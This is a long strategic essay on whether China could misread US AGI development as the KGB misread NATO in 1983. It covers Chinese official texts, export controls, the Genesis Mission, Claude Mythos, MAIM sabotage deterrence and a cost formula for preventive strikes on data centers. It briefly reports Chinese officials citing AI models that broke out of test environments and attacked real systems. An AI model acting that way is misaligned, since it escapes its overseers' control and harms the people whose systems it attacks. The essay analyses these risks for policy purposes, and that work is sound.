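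In a part of the essay that the extract leaves out, Qing Yuan complained that "certain countries" treat too much of AI as a security matter, impose round after round of export controls, and bypass the United Nations to form small clubs. According to Qing Yuan, this keeps eroding trust between the great powers and makes it hard for them to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. Qing Yuan also warned that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's error could quickly escalate a conflict. Andropov also expressed a fear of accidental war in 1983.

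The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was more conciliatory. On November 3 one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. According to *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, Wang also called on governments to deepen mutual trust, coordinate how they disclose software flaws, and build confidence in one another's AI systems. Wang attributed no hostile motive to anyone, but the press conference was about domestic rules, so there was little reason to discuss American intentions.

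The closest public equivalent to an intelligence service's view comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police. In September he published an article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. In the opening paragraph, printed in Caixin's *Minister of State Security Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance* (2026), he called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for strategic rivalry between great powers.

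Chen then listed six risks, which JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks* (2026) describes at length. The first was the threat to the party's rule from "hostile forces" that can use AI to mass-produce political rumors. The others, in order, were cyberattacks, espionage, foreign restrictions on technology, strains on law and government, and changes in warfare. The order suggests that he worries about American AI partly as a tool for undermining the party at home, a danger that can grow without a military crisis.

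Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, had given a similar list at a press conference two weeks earlier. According to CCTV News's *Cyberspace Administration: AI Faces Five Main Security Risks* (2026), Wang said several large technology companies had recently reported losing control of models, which had broken out of test environments and attacked real systems. Wang cited these incidents as a reason for vigilance about AI in general and did not treat them as hostile acts by the companies' home country.

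### Export controls and the charge of containment

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese officials describe such controls as an attempt to keep others behind. According to JRJ's text, Chen wrote that "relevant countries" invoke national security to restrict access to advanced technology, using "entity lists", technical controls, monopolized standards and closed ecosystems. The US Commerce Department calls its export blacklist the Entity List, so his readers would have known he meant the United States.

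At the September press conference, Wang Lihong accused certain countries of "technology hegemony". According to CCTV News, the accusation covered both export controls and false test reports on AI models, which these countries supposedly produce to smear their rivals' technology. If Chinese officials really believe this, they may also distrust accurate Western findings about the safety of AI models, including Chinese ones.

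In *The World Urgently Needs to Improve AI Governance*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhang Xiaoru (2026) wrote that a few developed countries were using every available means to preserve a technological monopoly. Zhang Xin was blunter in *How to Firmly Hold the Initiative in AI Governance*, an earlier opinion piece for the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. Zhang Xin argued that certain Western countries were trying to use AI to contain the development of others, and referred to the "small yard, high fence" policy, an American phrase for strict controls on a narrow group of technologies.

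The table covers six official or state-media texts and the motives they attribute to the United States, or to unnamed countries that clearly include it.

| Author or speaker | To hold others back | To gain lasting military dominance | To attack China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, speech of July 2026 as reported by Xinhua | Implied | No | No |
| Zhang Xiaoru, Xinhua, July 2026 | Yes, to keep a monopoly | No | No |
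| Wang Lihong, Cyberspace Administration, September 2026 | Yes, "technology hegemony" | No | No |
| Chen Yixin's six risks, September 2026 | Yes | Not stated, though he says better algorithms can decide who controls a battlefield | No, though he says American models make cyberattacks easier |
| Wang Ruomeng, planning agency, November 2026 | No | No | No |
| Qing Yuan, *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Yes | No | No |

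These writers' views draw on Xi's statements. In his July speech to an AI conference in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Control* (2026) quotes the sentence. In November, Qing Yuan repeated it almost word for word, along with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control and his list of safeguards. Chen told his readers to study Xi's statements "fully, accurately, and comprehensively" (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026).

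Five official complaints about technology barriers are therefore closer to one statement of policy than to five separate assessments. They are good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to say, but much weaker evidence of how many officials believe it or whether some privately hold a more pessimistic view.

The charge of containment has some basis, since the United States restricts exports for openly strategic reasons. Chinese and American officials disagree mainly about whether the purpose is narrow, to keep certain technologies out of military hands, or broad, to stop China's development. A Chinese leader who believes the purpose is broad has reason to build a domestic chip industry and distrust American proposals, but need not expect a war.

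### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project comparison

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is instead meant to speed up scientific research by linking AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. But American officials described its urgency and ambition as comparable to those of the Manhattan Project, and Chinese writers adopted the phrase.

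The commentary account Xinzhi Observatory placed the comparison near the top of its article *The US Formally Launches the Genesis Mission* (2026). It presents the rivalry as one over how to organize science. It describes an attempt to change the rules of scientific competition, and asks whether the United States can build the world's fastest machine for discovery. It also mentions American doubts, such as the worry that short grants with frequent cuts will harm long-term research.

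Wang Fang (2026) gave a matter-of-fact account of the first grants in *First AI Research Grants Under the US Genesis Mission Announced*, published in *China Science Daily*, a newspaper for researchers. Wang reported that 277 of the 278 winning projects would get between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months of work, while the remaining one received $60 million to develop a system that can design, build and run nuclear reactors. The article also included an American physicist's concern that the money might come out of other research budgets. Readers would have found a large civilian program with familiar disputes over funding, which is much less alarming than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests.

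Chinese readers also learned that Washington presents Genesis as part of a contest with China. Guancha's *Even in the Cold War, America Never Faced Anything Like China* (2026) summarizes a *South China Morning Post* report on a White House science plan. In the plan, the White House warned that Chinese research spending had reached American levels, a situation the United States had not faced even during the Cold War. The White House then promised more than $5 billion for Genesis and related projects. Chinese analysts can conclude from these public statements that Genesis is meant to keep the United States ahead, though a wish to stay ahead in science is weak evidence of a wish for military domination.

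### Claude Mythos as a threat and a model to copy

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected organizations. Chinese comments on Mythos became more pointed over the following months. In July Zhang Xiaoru wrote that the model had caused concern in finance and technology because it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to attack them. Zhang treated this as one of several risks of rapid progress, along with false answers and data leaks from AI agents.

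By September Chen was presenting Mythos as a danger to China in particular. He cited it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattack and defense were entering a fully automated phase. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks, which created serious risks for Chinese infrastructure. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

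Western governments largely agree with Chen's assessment of what the models can do. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that advanced AI could change cyber operations within months. A Chinese security minister would have been careless to ignore the danger. Chen's article is less balanced about who might cause it, because it does not mention China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

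The Chinese technology industry responded by trying to catch up. Zhou Hongyi (2026), in *ISC.AI 2026: Full Text of Zhou Hongyi's Speech*, called in June for a Chinese version of Mythos and introduced an AI agent that searches for software flaws. Zhou Hongyi founded the security company 360, which sells such products, so he had a commercial reason to stress the threat. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reported in September that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had beaten both GPT-5.6 and the later Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws. Zhou Li treated this ability as a source of national pride, whereas Chen had described it as a danger in American hands.

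Writers addressing foreigners interpreted Mythos differently. A commentary on China-US Focus, an English-language site, argued that the "Mythos Moment" showed the need for international cooperation, and that China sees itself as a defender of global AI security rather than a strategic competitor. Chen had told Chinese officials that AI was an arena of strategic rivalry between great powers. Both statements may be partly sincere, but an analyst who read only the English one would underestimate how competitive Beijing's outlook is.

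### State control, military use and talk of strikes

A closer partnership between Washington and the AI companies could make a commercial race look like a government program. Zhou Li wrote that the United States treats AI as an important national security tool and is tightening state control after long leaving the industry alone. Zhou cited talks about placing roughly 5 percent of the leading companies' shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. Zhou also cited Stargate, a $500 billion plan for computing centers, and interpreted it as an effort to consolidate the American advantage.

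Since June 2026, the federal government has also had access to top models before their release. Zhou did not mention this when discussing American state control, though it would have supported the argument. The omission is a small reason to doubt that Chinese analysts seize on every sign of cooperation between Washington and the labs.

Foreign media had reported that the US military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, yet the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Zhou also thought this exposed deep conflicts inside the US government over who controls AI. An observer who believed in a single hidden American plan would have had difficulty explaining such a public dispute.

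Chen drew a military lesson from the same war between the United States, Israel and Iran. According to JRJ, he wrote that AI had helped combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions, and was moving from a supporting role to a key one. He concluded that the side with better algorithms could take the initiative on the battlefield. This is an argument for modernizing Chinese forces, and many American officers would agree with his reasoning. He did not write that the United States was seeking permanent superiority in order to attack China.

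One Chinese news item, Kankan News's *AI Expert: Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows America Is Anxious* (2026), does accuse Americans of proposing an attack. Published on September 5, it denounced a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It said the think tank had proposed military strikes on data centers to stop China from reaching AGI first, and that the proposal exposed America's "black hand".

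The details in the same item are more limited, describing the author, Jacob Stokes, as urging the Pentagon and other agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to carry out such strikes. That is still a serious proposal, but Kankan News blurred the difference between studying an option and recommending it, and between a think tank and the government. If a Chinese intelligence officer forwarded only the headline, a reader in Beijing could mistake a researcher's suggestion for American policy.

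### How seriously Beijing takes AGI

A Chinese leader might take advanced AI seriously because he believes that future systems could escape human control, or because he believes that the first country to build AGI would gain decisive power over all others. The second belief would give him much more reason to fear an American program.

Chinese official texts now provide strong evidence of the first belief, at least as a public position. One is the *Qiushi* essay, and another is the new version of the AI safety framework that the Cyberspace Administration published in September. Martin reports that the framework identifies "loss of control" as a core risk, although it is guidance without legal force. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that it warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping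 human control*, reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic researchers warned that powerful models might escape control.

There is much less evidence of the second belief, that one country could use AGI to dominate the rest. Qing Yuan does not make this claim, and it is not among Chen's six risks. Official policy focuses on practical uses of AI. In Cowhig's translation, Chen summarizes Xi's policy as self-reliance, national mobilization of resources and "an application-oriented approach". Cowhig also describes the government's AI Plus initiative of 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry, consumer goods, public services, government, scientific research and international cooperation.

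China's emphasis on applications does not rule out an interest in AGI. AI Plus includes automated research, and private companies can develop frontier models while ministries promote AI in factories and hospitals. Zhou Li reported that Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July, had 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. It ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison.

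Some Chinese scientists have doubted that large language models will lead to AGI soon. *Large Models and Their Development Trends*, a text from around 2024 by Tsinghua University's AIR research institute in Beijing, estimated that AGI might take ten or even twenty years. It criticized existing models as far less efficient than the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and argued that the field needed new algorithms. But it also said that ChatGPT had revealed a path toward AGI, and predicted that models would become agents that can improve their own next versions.

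The institute's estimate is also too old, by this field's standards, to treat as the Chinese view in late 2026. A later review, the *2025 Annual Overview & Action Recommendations* (2025) from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists "Multi-Path Exploration of AGI" among the year's main developments. The phrase suggests that AGI had become a normal research goal by then and that the Tsinghua institute saw more than one way to reach it.

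Western commentators sometimes take Chinese silence as a lack of concern. *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) collected warnings by the leaders of American labs and concluded that China was not producing the same kind of essay, but instead "pragmatically ships" products. Two months later, *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion. This does not directly refute Parekh's claim, which compared company leaders' essays, but it shows how quickly an argument from silence can become outdated.

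Chinese commentators also sound confident about their country's position. Zhou Li wrote that the gap with the United States at the frontier was still narrowing. Phoenix cited a study in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads worldwide over the past year and American ones 15.8 percent. In 1981, by contrast, Soviet intelligence officers were privately gloomy about their country's economy. If Chinese officials share the commentators' confidence, they have less reason than the KGB had to fear that time is running out.

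These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Downloads measure which models people can get and afford, and the ranking leaves out anything American labs have not released. Chinese officials also have good reasons not to announce that a rival may soon gain a decisive advantage, since saying so could discourage investors and embarrass the party. The absence of this fear from public texts is therefore only modest evidence that leaders do not feel it.

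### Where Beijing wants to cooperate

Some Chinese officials and scholars want to discuss AI risks with the United States, though they differ about where to start. At a summit in September 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. According to Phoenix, they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These agreements are better evidence of official interest than a general call for harmony, because they commit both governments to specific contacts. The channel's value will depend on who uses it and how quickly they answer.

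In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan recommended starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and using successful projects to build trust. The advice is realistic, given how little the two governments trust each other. But it would delay cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous, until these projects had improved relations.

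*Beyond the AI race*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, recommends talks on safety standards, crisis communication, risk evaluation and confidence-building measures, even while competition continues. It also argues against judging the future of AI by frontier model rankings alone. In China Daily, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong proposed technical safety standards as a practical starting point, citing civil aviation as an example. Both texts appeared in English and are partly addressed to foreign readers, but their proposals are specific enough for American officials to test by accepting them.

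Beijing's interest in AI safety has not made it willing to slow development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported the refusal in the same week as Chen's article. Beijing may have refused because it suspects the US of trying to contain China and sees a pause as a way to preserve the American lead, or simply because it wants AI's economic benefits. The refusal alone therefore does not show how Beijing interprets American motives.

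### Evidence of Chinese intelligence collection

None of the Chinese officials quoted above describes an effort to watch American labs for signs of an AGI breakthrough. Chen's comments on espionage are about foreign spying on China. In the list published by JRJ, he accused foreign intelligence services of using AI to gather Chinese state data and trade secrets, and warned that careless Chinese users were feeding sensitive information into foreign AI products.

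Martin mentions two cases of Chinese activity, but neither is evidence that Beijing is collecting indicators of American progress toward AGI. In the first, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to search for software flaws and had found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. In the second, leaked documents appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on the infrastructure of neighboring countries.

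Such an effort may well exist. American labs are an obvious target for a government that considers AI a main arena of great-power rivalry. An intelligence service would want to keep its list of indicators secret, as the KGB did, so published Chinese texts would probably look much the same whether or not the Ministry of State Security had one.

Chinese officials can also learn much about American AI without spies. Their warnings about models that escaped from tests draw on the companies' own disclosures, and Phoenix cites incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic made public. These disclosures give Beijing evidence that the labs sometimes lose control of their systems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington directs everything the labs do. They reveal much less about models the companies have not released, or about what the US government would do with an AGI.

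## Could China read US AI development as the KGB read NATO?

No public evidence shows that China runs an effort like RYAN against American AI labs, so the comparison with the KGB is an inference about how such an effort could go wrong. Some parts of the comparison are much stronger than others. Americans have already published a premise as frightening as the one behind RYAN, and most outward signs of a secret AGI program would also appear at an ordinary AI company. But Chinese leaders would have more time than Andropov did, much more open information, and less reason to think their country was losing.

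### The claim that the first AGI wins

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. The nearest counterpart in the AI rivalry is the claim that the first country with AGI will gain decisive power over all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

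Aschenbrenner's example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough.

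He also thought the leader could disarm a nuclear rival. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missiles, tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every surviving missile. To a Chinese planner, this would look like a first strike backed by a missile defense, the same combination Warsaw Pact leaders could imagine after Reagan's 1983 speech.

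The KGB's premise was about American intentions, while Aschenbrenner's is mainly about power. To see an American AGI as an approaching attack, a Chinese leader would also have to believe that the United States would build it first, that it would give the United States a decisive advantage, that Washington would control it, and that Washington would use it to subdue China. If he gave each of these four steps a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all four would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent, whereas a worst-case assessment treats all four as certain.

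He can find some support for the last step in American writing. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He meant something like the nuclear nonproliferation system, but a reader in Beijing could easily take it as a plan for domination.

Aschenbrenner was a private citizen, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Many American predictions about AGI come from people with money at stake. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, advises Washington not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival is insecure. His advice appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Mueller admits that the government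 has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that need investors. A Chinese analyst could quote those companies' sales pitches accurately and still mistake them for government strategy.

### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, another political scientist in the collection, rejects the idea that AGI could make a nuclear power defenseless. An attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon on the first attempt, using a plan it could not test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks, and add other ways of delivering warheads. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge lead in AI and industry could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

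Fearon makes a similar argument about coercion, which is closer to what Andropov feared when he spoke of checkmate. A government that faces a threat to its vital interests can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, however strong its opponent's economy is. Fearon's argument is strong because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives or how intelligent it is, but it requires the defender to keep its forces well protected, and China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

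The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. It argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that the technology will probably arrive in many steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one side absolute control. AI's rapid progress casts more doubt on the long transition he expects than on his point about unevenness.

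Even if the skeptics are right, a Chinese leader might not believe them. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. The Soviet case supports him, since the KGB looked for signs of an attack that the United States was not planning.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a rival's AGI would mean lasting defeat, a government has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

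MAIM is supposed to deter countries from bidding for sole control of superintelligence, because every government can foresee that its rivals would notice the bid and sabotage it. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to physically destroying data centers. To keep any sabotage limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to communicate, build data centers far from cities, and learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

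In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt warned that rivals "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. They also described MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". A Chinese reader might reasonably wonder whether Americans would accept the same threat against themselves.

Under MAIM, both governments would need to watch each other's labs constantly, and a mistaken report could lead to an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which Americans see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The article also describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first.

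Mazarr quotes an earlier critique he wrote with two RAND colleagues, in which they expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had used a similar image to describe 1983. Neither Mazarr nor AI Frontiers mentions RYAN, but they describe a very similar danger.

Mazarr has two further objections. The threat is not believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And MAIM depends on a threat to act first, whereas Cold War deterrence worked because both sides could survive an attack and retaliate, which reduced the pressure to strike first. Wildeford also doubts MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns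 that a large first-mover advantage would push governments to launch unsafe systems before their rivals could.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely in any case and that the right measures could make them stabilizing. This fairly answers critics who treat MAIM as a policy that governments could decline. It is less convincing about what governments can learn from observation, because the stabilizing measures require them to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, which the KGB never learned to do with NATO exercises.

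### When sabotage would look worthwhile

Attacking a rival's AGI project would be preventive rather than preemptive, because it would aim to stop a danger before it develops. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might tempt governments to launch such an attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that the danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring a decisive advantage. If so, convincing leaders that AGI is important could make an attack more likely, even when the arguments are honest.

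Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to gain and use such an advantage, *L* the loss this would cause, *s* the share of the danger that sabotage would remove, and *C* the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Looking only at these costs, a government would find sabotage worthwhile when:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *L* is 20 times *C*. If sabotage would remove half of the danger, it looks worthwhile once *p* passes 10 percent. If it would remove only a tenth, because the rival has many data centers and can rebuild, *p* must pass 50 percent. For this reason, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US AI industry more resilient, which lowers *s* without threatening anyone.

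The arithmetic is less reassuring for covert attacks. If a hidden cyberattack costs a tenth as much as a missile strike and also removes a tenth of the danger, it looks worthwhile once *p* passes 5 percent. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI cost the attacker very little, and that threats of retaliation may not deter someone who expects to stay hidden. After one confirmed case of secret sabotage, an accidental data center fire or a failed training run could also look like an attack, and the victim might retaliate for an accident.

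China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing might let the Americans build AGI first, copy it, and try to put it to better use. In that case, China would spy on American labs but have little reason to damage them. Its spies would collect much the same information as spies preparing for sabotage, so Washington could not easily tell whether China meant to copy the labs' work or sabotage it.

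### Eight signs with ordinary explanations

Some entries in the KGB's catalog would apply easily to AI. The KGB told officers to look for the president consulting "influential members of business circles" about an attack, and for governments taking over commercial communication networks. A Chinese officer with a similar list might report that AI executives had visited the White House, or that federal officials were testing a company's newest model.

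The list below is invented because no Chinese list of this kind is public. Its last column gives rough judgments because nobody has published measured frequencies for most of these signs.

| Sign in the United States | Hostile reading | Ordinary reading | How common it is anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds a very large data center | It is preparing to train an AGI that will give Washington control | Customers are using more AI | Very common |
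| A lab keeps a powerful model unreleased | The government is saving it for secret use | The lab is testing it, or it costs too much to run | Normal at every leading lab |
| A lab publishes less research | Officials have ordered secrecy | The lab is protecting ideas from competitors | Common, and likely to grow with competition |
| Lab employees get security clearances | The lab has joined a weapons program | The lab has a defense contract or needs briefings on spies | Common among defense contractors |
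| The government gets early access to models | The military is choosing weapons | Officials are checking for dangerous abilities | Routine for top models since June 2026 |
| Washington tightens export controls on chips | It wants to hold China back just before a breakthrough | It is closing gaps in an existing policy | Several rounds since 2022 |
| A lab restricts visitors and access to its systems | It is hiding a breakthrough | It fears theft | Increasingly common |
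| AI executives visit the White House often | They are planning a joint project | They are lobbying, or attending a public event | Very common |

Each of these signs is some evidence of a secret government AGI project, which would probably need large data centers and tight security. But the same signs often appear without such a project, so each one should change an analyst's estimate very little. For example, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in 2025 that two years earlier companies had sometimes held finished models for many months before release, while outside testing now took days or weeks. A longer delay in releasing a model might mean only that a company was being careful again.

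A single event could also produce many of the signs. Suppose an American lab discovers that foreign hackers have copied one of its models. It publishes less, restricts access to its systems, and postpones its next release. Some employees get clearances so that intelligence officers can brief them, and the US government tightens export controls. A Chinese analyst who did not know about the theft would see five of the eight signs within a few months. If the hackers were Chinese, he would be seeing the American reaction to his own government's spying, much as the KGB could mistake expulsions of its officers for preparations for war.

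A better list of indicators would include reassuring ones. American labs sell many of their strongest models to the public, which takes computing power that a crash program would use. They also compete for one another's researchers and quarrel with the government in public. A Chinese analyst could track this without a spy, and each month it continued, he would have to lower his estimate of the likelihood of a crash program.

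He could also look for steps that a company would have no commercial reason to take. A lab might turn away paying customers to free up its chips, rival labs might pool their computing power under government direction, or leading researchers from several companies might move to one guarded site. These steps are costly and rare, like moving nuclear warheads out of storage, so they would justify serious attention.

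However, a real breakthrough might come without any of these signs. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. AI Frontiers uses the case to argue that counting chips and data centers can miss advances in algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Anxious analysts would be tempted to add weaker and weaker signs to their list. The KGB's list grew very long in a similar way, because the agency could not know in advance how a war would start.

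### American worst-case assumptions about China

American writers also plan on the worst case. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that Americans should assume they "will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", though he admitted that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. He based the argument on what China could do, such as build power plants quickly and steal algorithms from poorly guarded American labs, and on what its government had done to its own people. This is good reason to prepare for strong competition, but it is only weak evidence that Beijing had decided to race for AGI.

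Later evidence about that decision is mixed. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI news site Transformer, argues that the American story of a race may rest on basic misconceptions about Chinese priorities. But *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, after an $8 billion investment fund the year before. Aschenbrenner was right to expect a large mobilization, though data centers can serve factories and chatbots as well as an AGI project.

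The CNAS report shows how a worst case can shape policy even when analysts consider it uncertain. It finds that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community, and might never be. It still recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China succeeds first. Chinese officials could see these recommendations as evidence that the United States intended to deny China AGI by force or theft, even if American officials saw them as sensible precautions.

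Summaries of the report dropped some of its qualifications. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the report as "suggesting military strikes". Like the Chinese news item that denounced the report, the entry blurs the difference between studying strikes and recommending them. If a Chinese officer collected both the report and the OECD entry, Beijing could mistake one think tank's work for two separate warnings, one of them apparently from an international organization.

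American intelligence argued over worst-case assessment in 1976, when George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let outside experts known as Team B study the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts. The panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had underestimated a Soviet drive for superiority. It found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, but suggested that such a system might already be in use. Its forecast for the number of Soviet Backfire bombers turned out far too high. Team B accused the CIA's analysts of mirror-imaging, that is, of assuming that Soviet leaders wanted stable deterrence as Americans did.

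The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board made the same accusation in 1990, but used it to argue that Soviet leaders had been more frightened than the CIA thought. An analyst who avoids mirror-imaging therefore still does not know whether a rival is more aggressive or more afraid than he assumed. The board also rejected "competitive analyses" like Team B's as a remedy, arguing that an intelligence estimate should not come from "a governmental debating society". It wanted one group of analysts to take several explanations seriously.

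A worst-case assessment can do great harm even if nobody attacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which used 0.4 percent of American economic output in 1944. The Soviet Union then stole the project's secrets and got a bomb sooner. This argument is partly hindsight, because Americans in 1942 had good reason to fear a German bomb. Still, it suggests that a Chinese mistake about American AGI would probably first lead to a larger Chinese program and more spying. Americans could then cite both as proof that their own worst-case assessment had been correct.

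### Where the comparison fails

The KGB was looking for an attack that Washington was not planning. But American companies openly say that they want to build AGI or superintelligence, so a Chinese analyst who reports that they are trying is right. It is harder for him to judge how close they are and what the US government would do with the result, and he can make serious errors about both.

He also has far more public evidence about American AI than the KGB had about nuclear war plans. American labs publish safety reports and test results, and outsiders can use many of their models. But the strongest systems may stay inside the labs for months. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that governments may not recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives, though strategists often assume they will.

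Only three NATO governments, the American, British and French, had their own nuclear weapons, whereas at least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Much of what looks like preparation against China may be aimed at a competitor in California. But Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who wrote the collection's opening argument, points out that companies can misread or provoke foreign governments without any official choosing to.

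The greatest difference is how much time leaders have to respond. Soviet leaders feared having only minutes to respond to a missile attack, but no event at an American lab would force a Chinese leader to launch anything that quickly. Fearon notes that turning a new idea into a usable weapon takes engineering, production and training, and a government could use that time to check a report.

Some writers expect much faster change. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which superintelligence develops in minutes, hours or days. Aschenbrenner thought the first superintelligent systems might be able to disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone, without waiting for factories to build anything. Beijing would therefore be most likely to run out of time to react in the case of a cyberattack. Even so, a very fast breakthrough might be over before any intelligence service detected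 it, so the possibility of one is a poor reason to attack on early and ambiguous signs.

China's position also differs from the Soviet Union's in the early 1980s, when the VRYAN model's score for Soviet power was falling. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese views find that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best AI model. A government with this outlook can wait for better evidence before it acts.

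Chinese leaders might start to think that delay was dangerous if export controls began to slow Chinese companies badly, or if an American lab announced a system far beyond anything in China. Mueller compares this possibility with Japan in 1941, when its leaders started a disastrous war because they found the alternative intolerable. He thinks Chinese leaders could feel the same about a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

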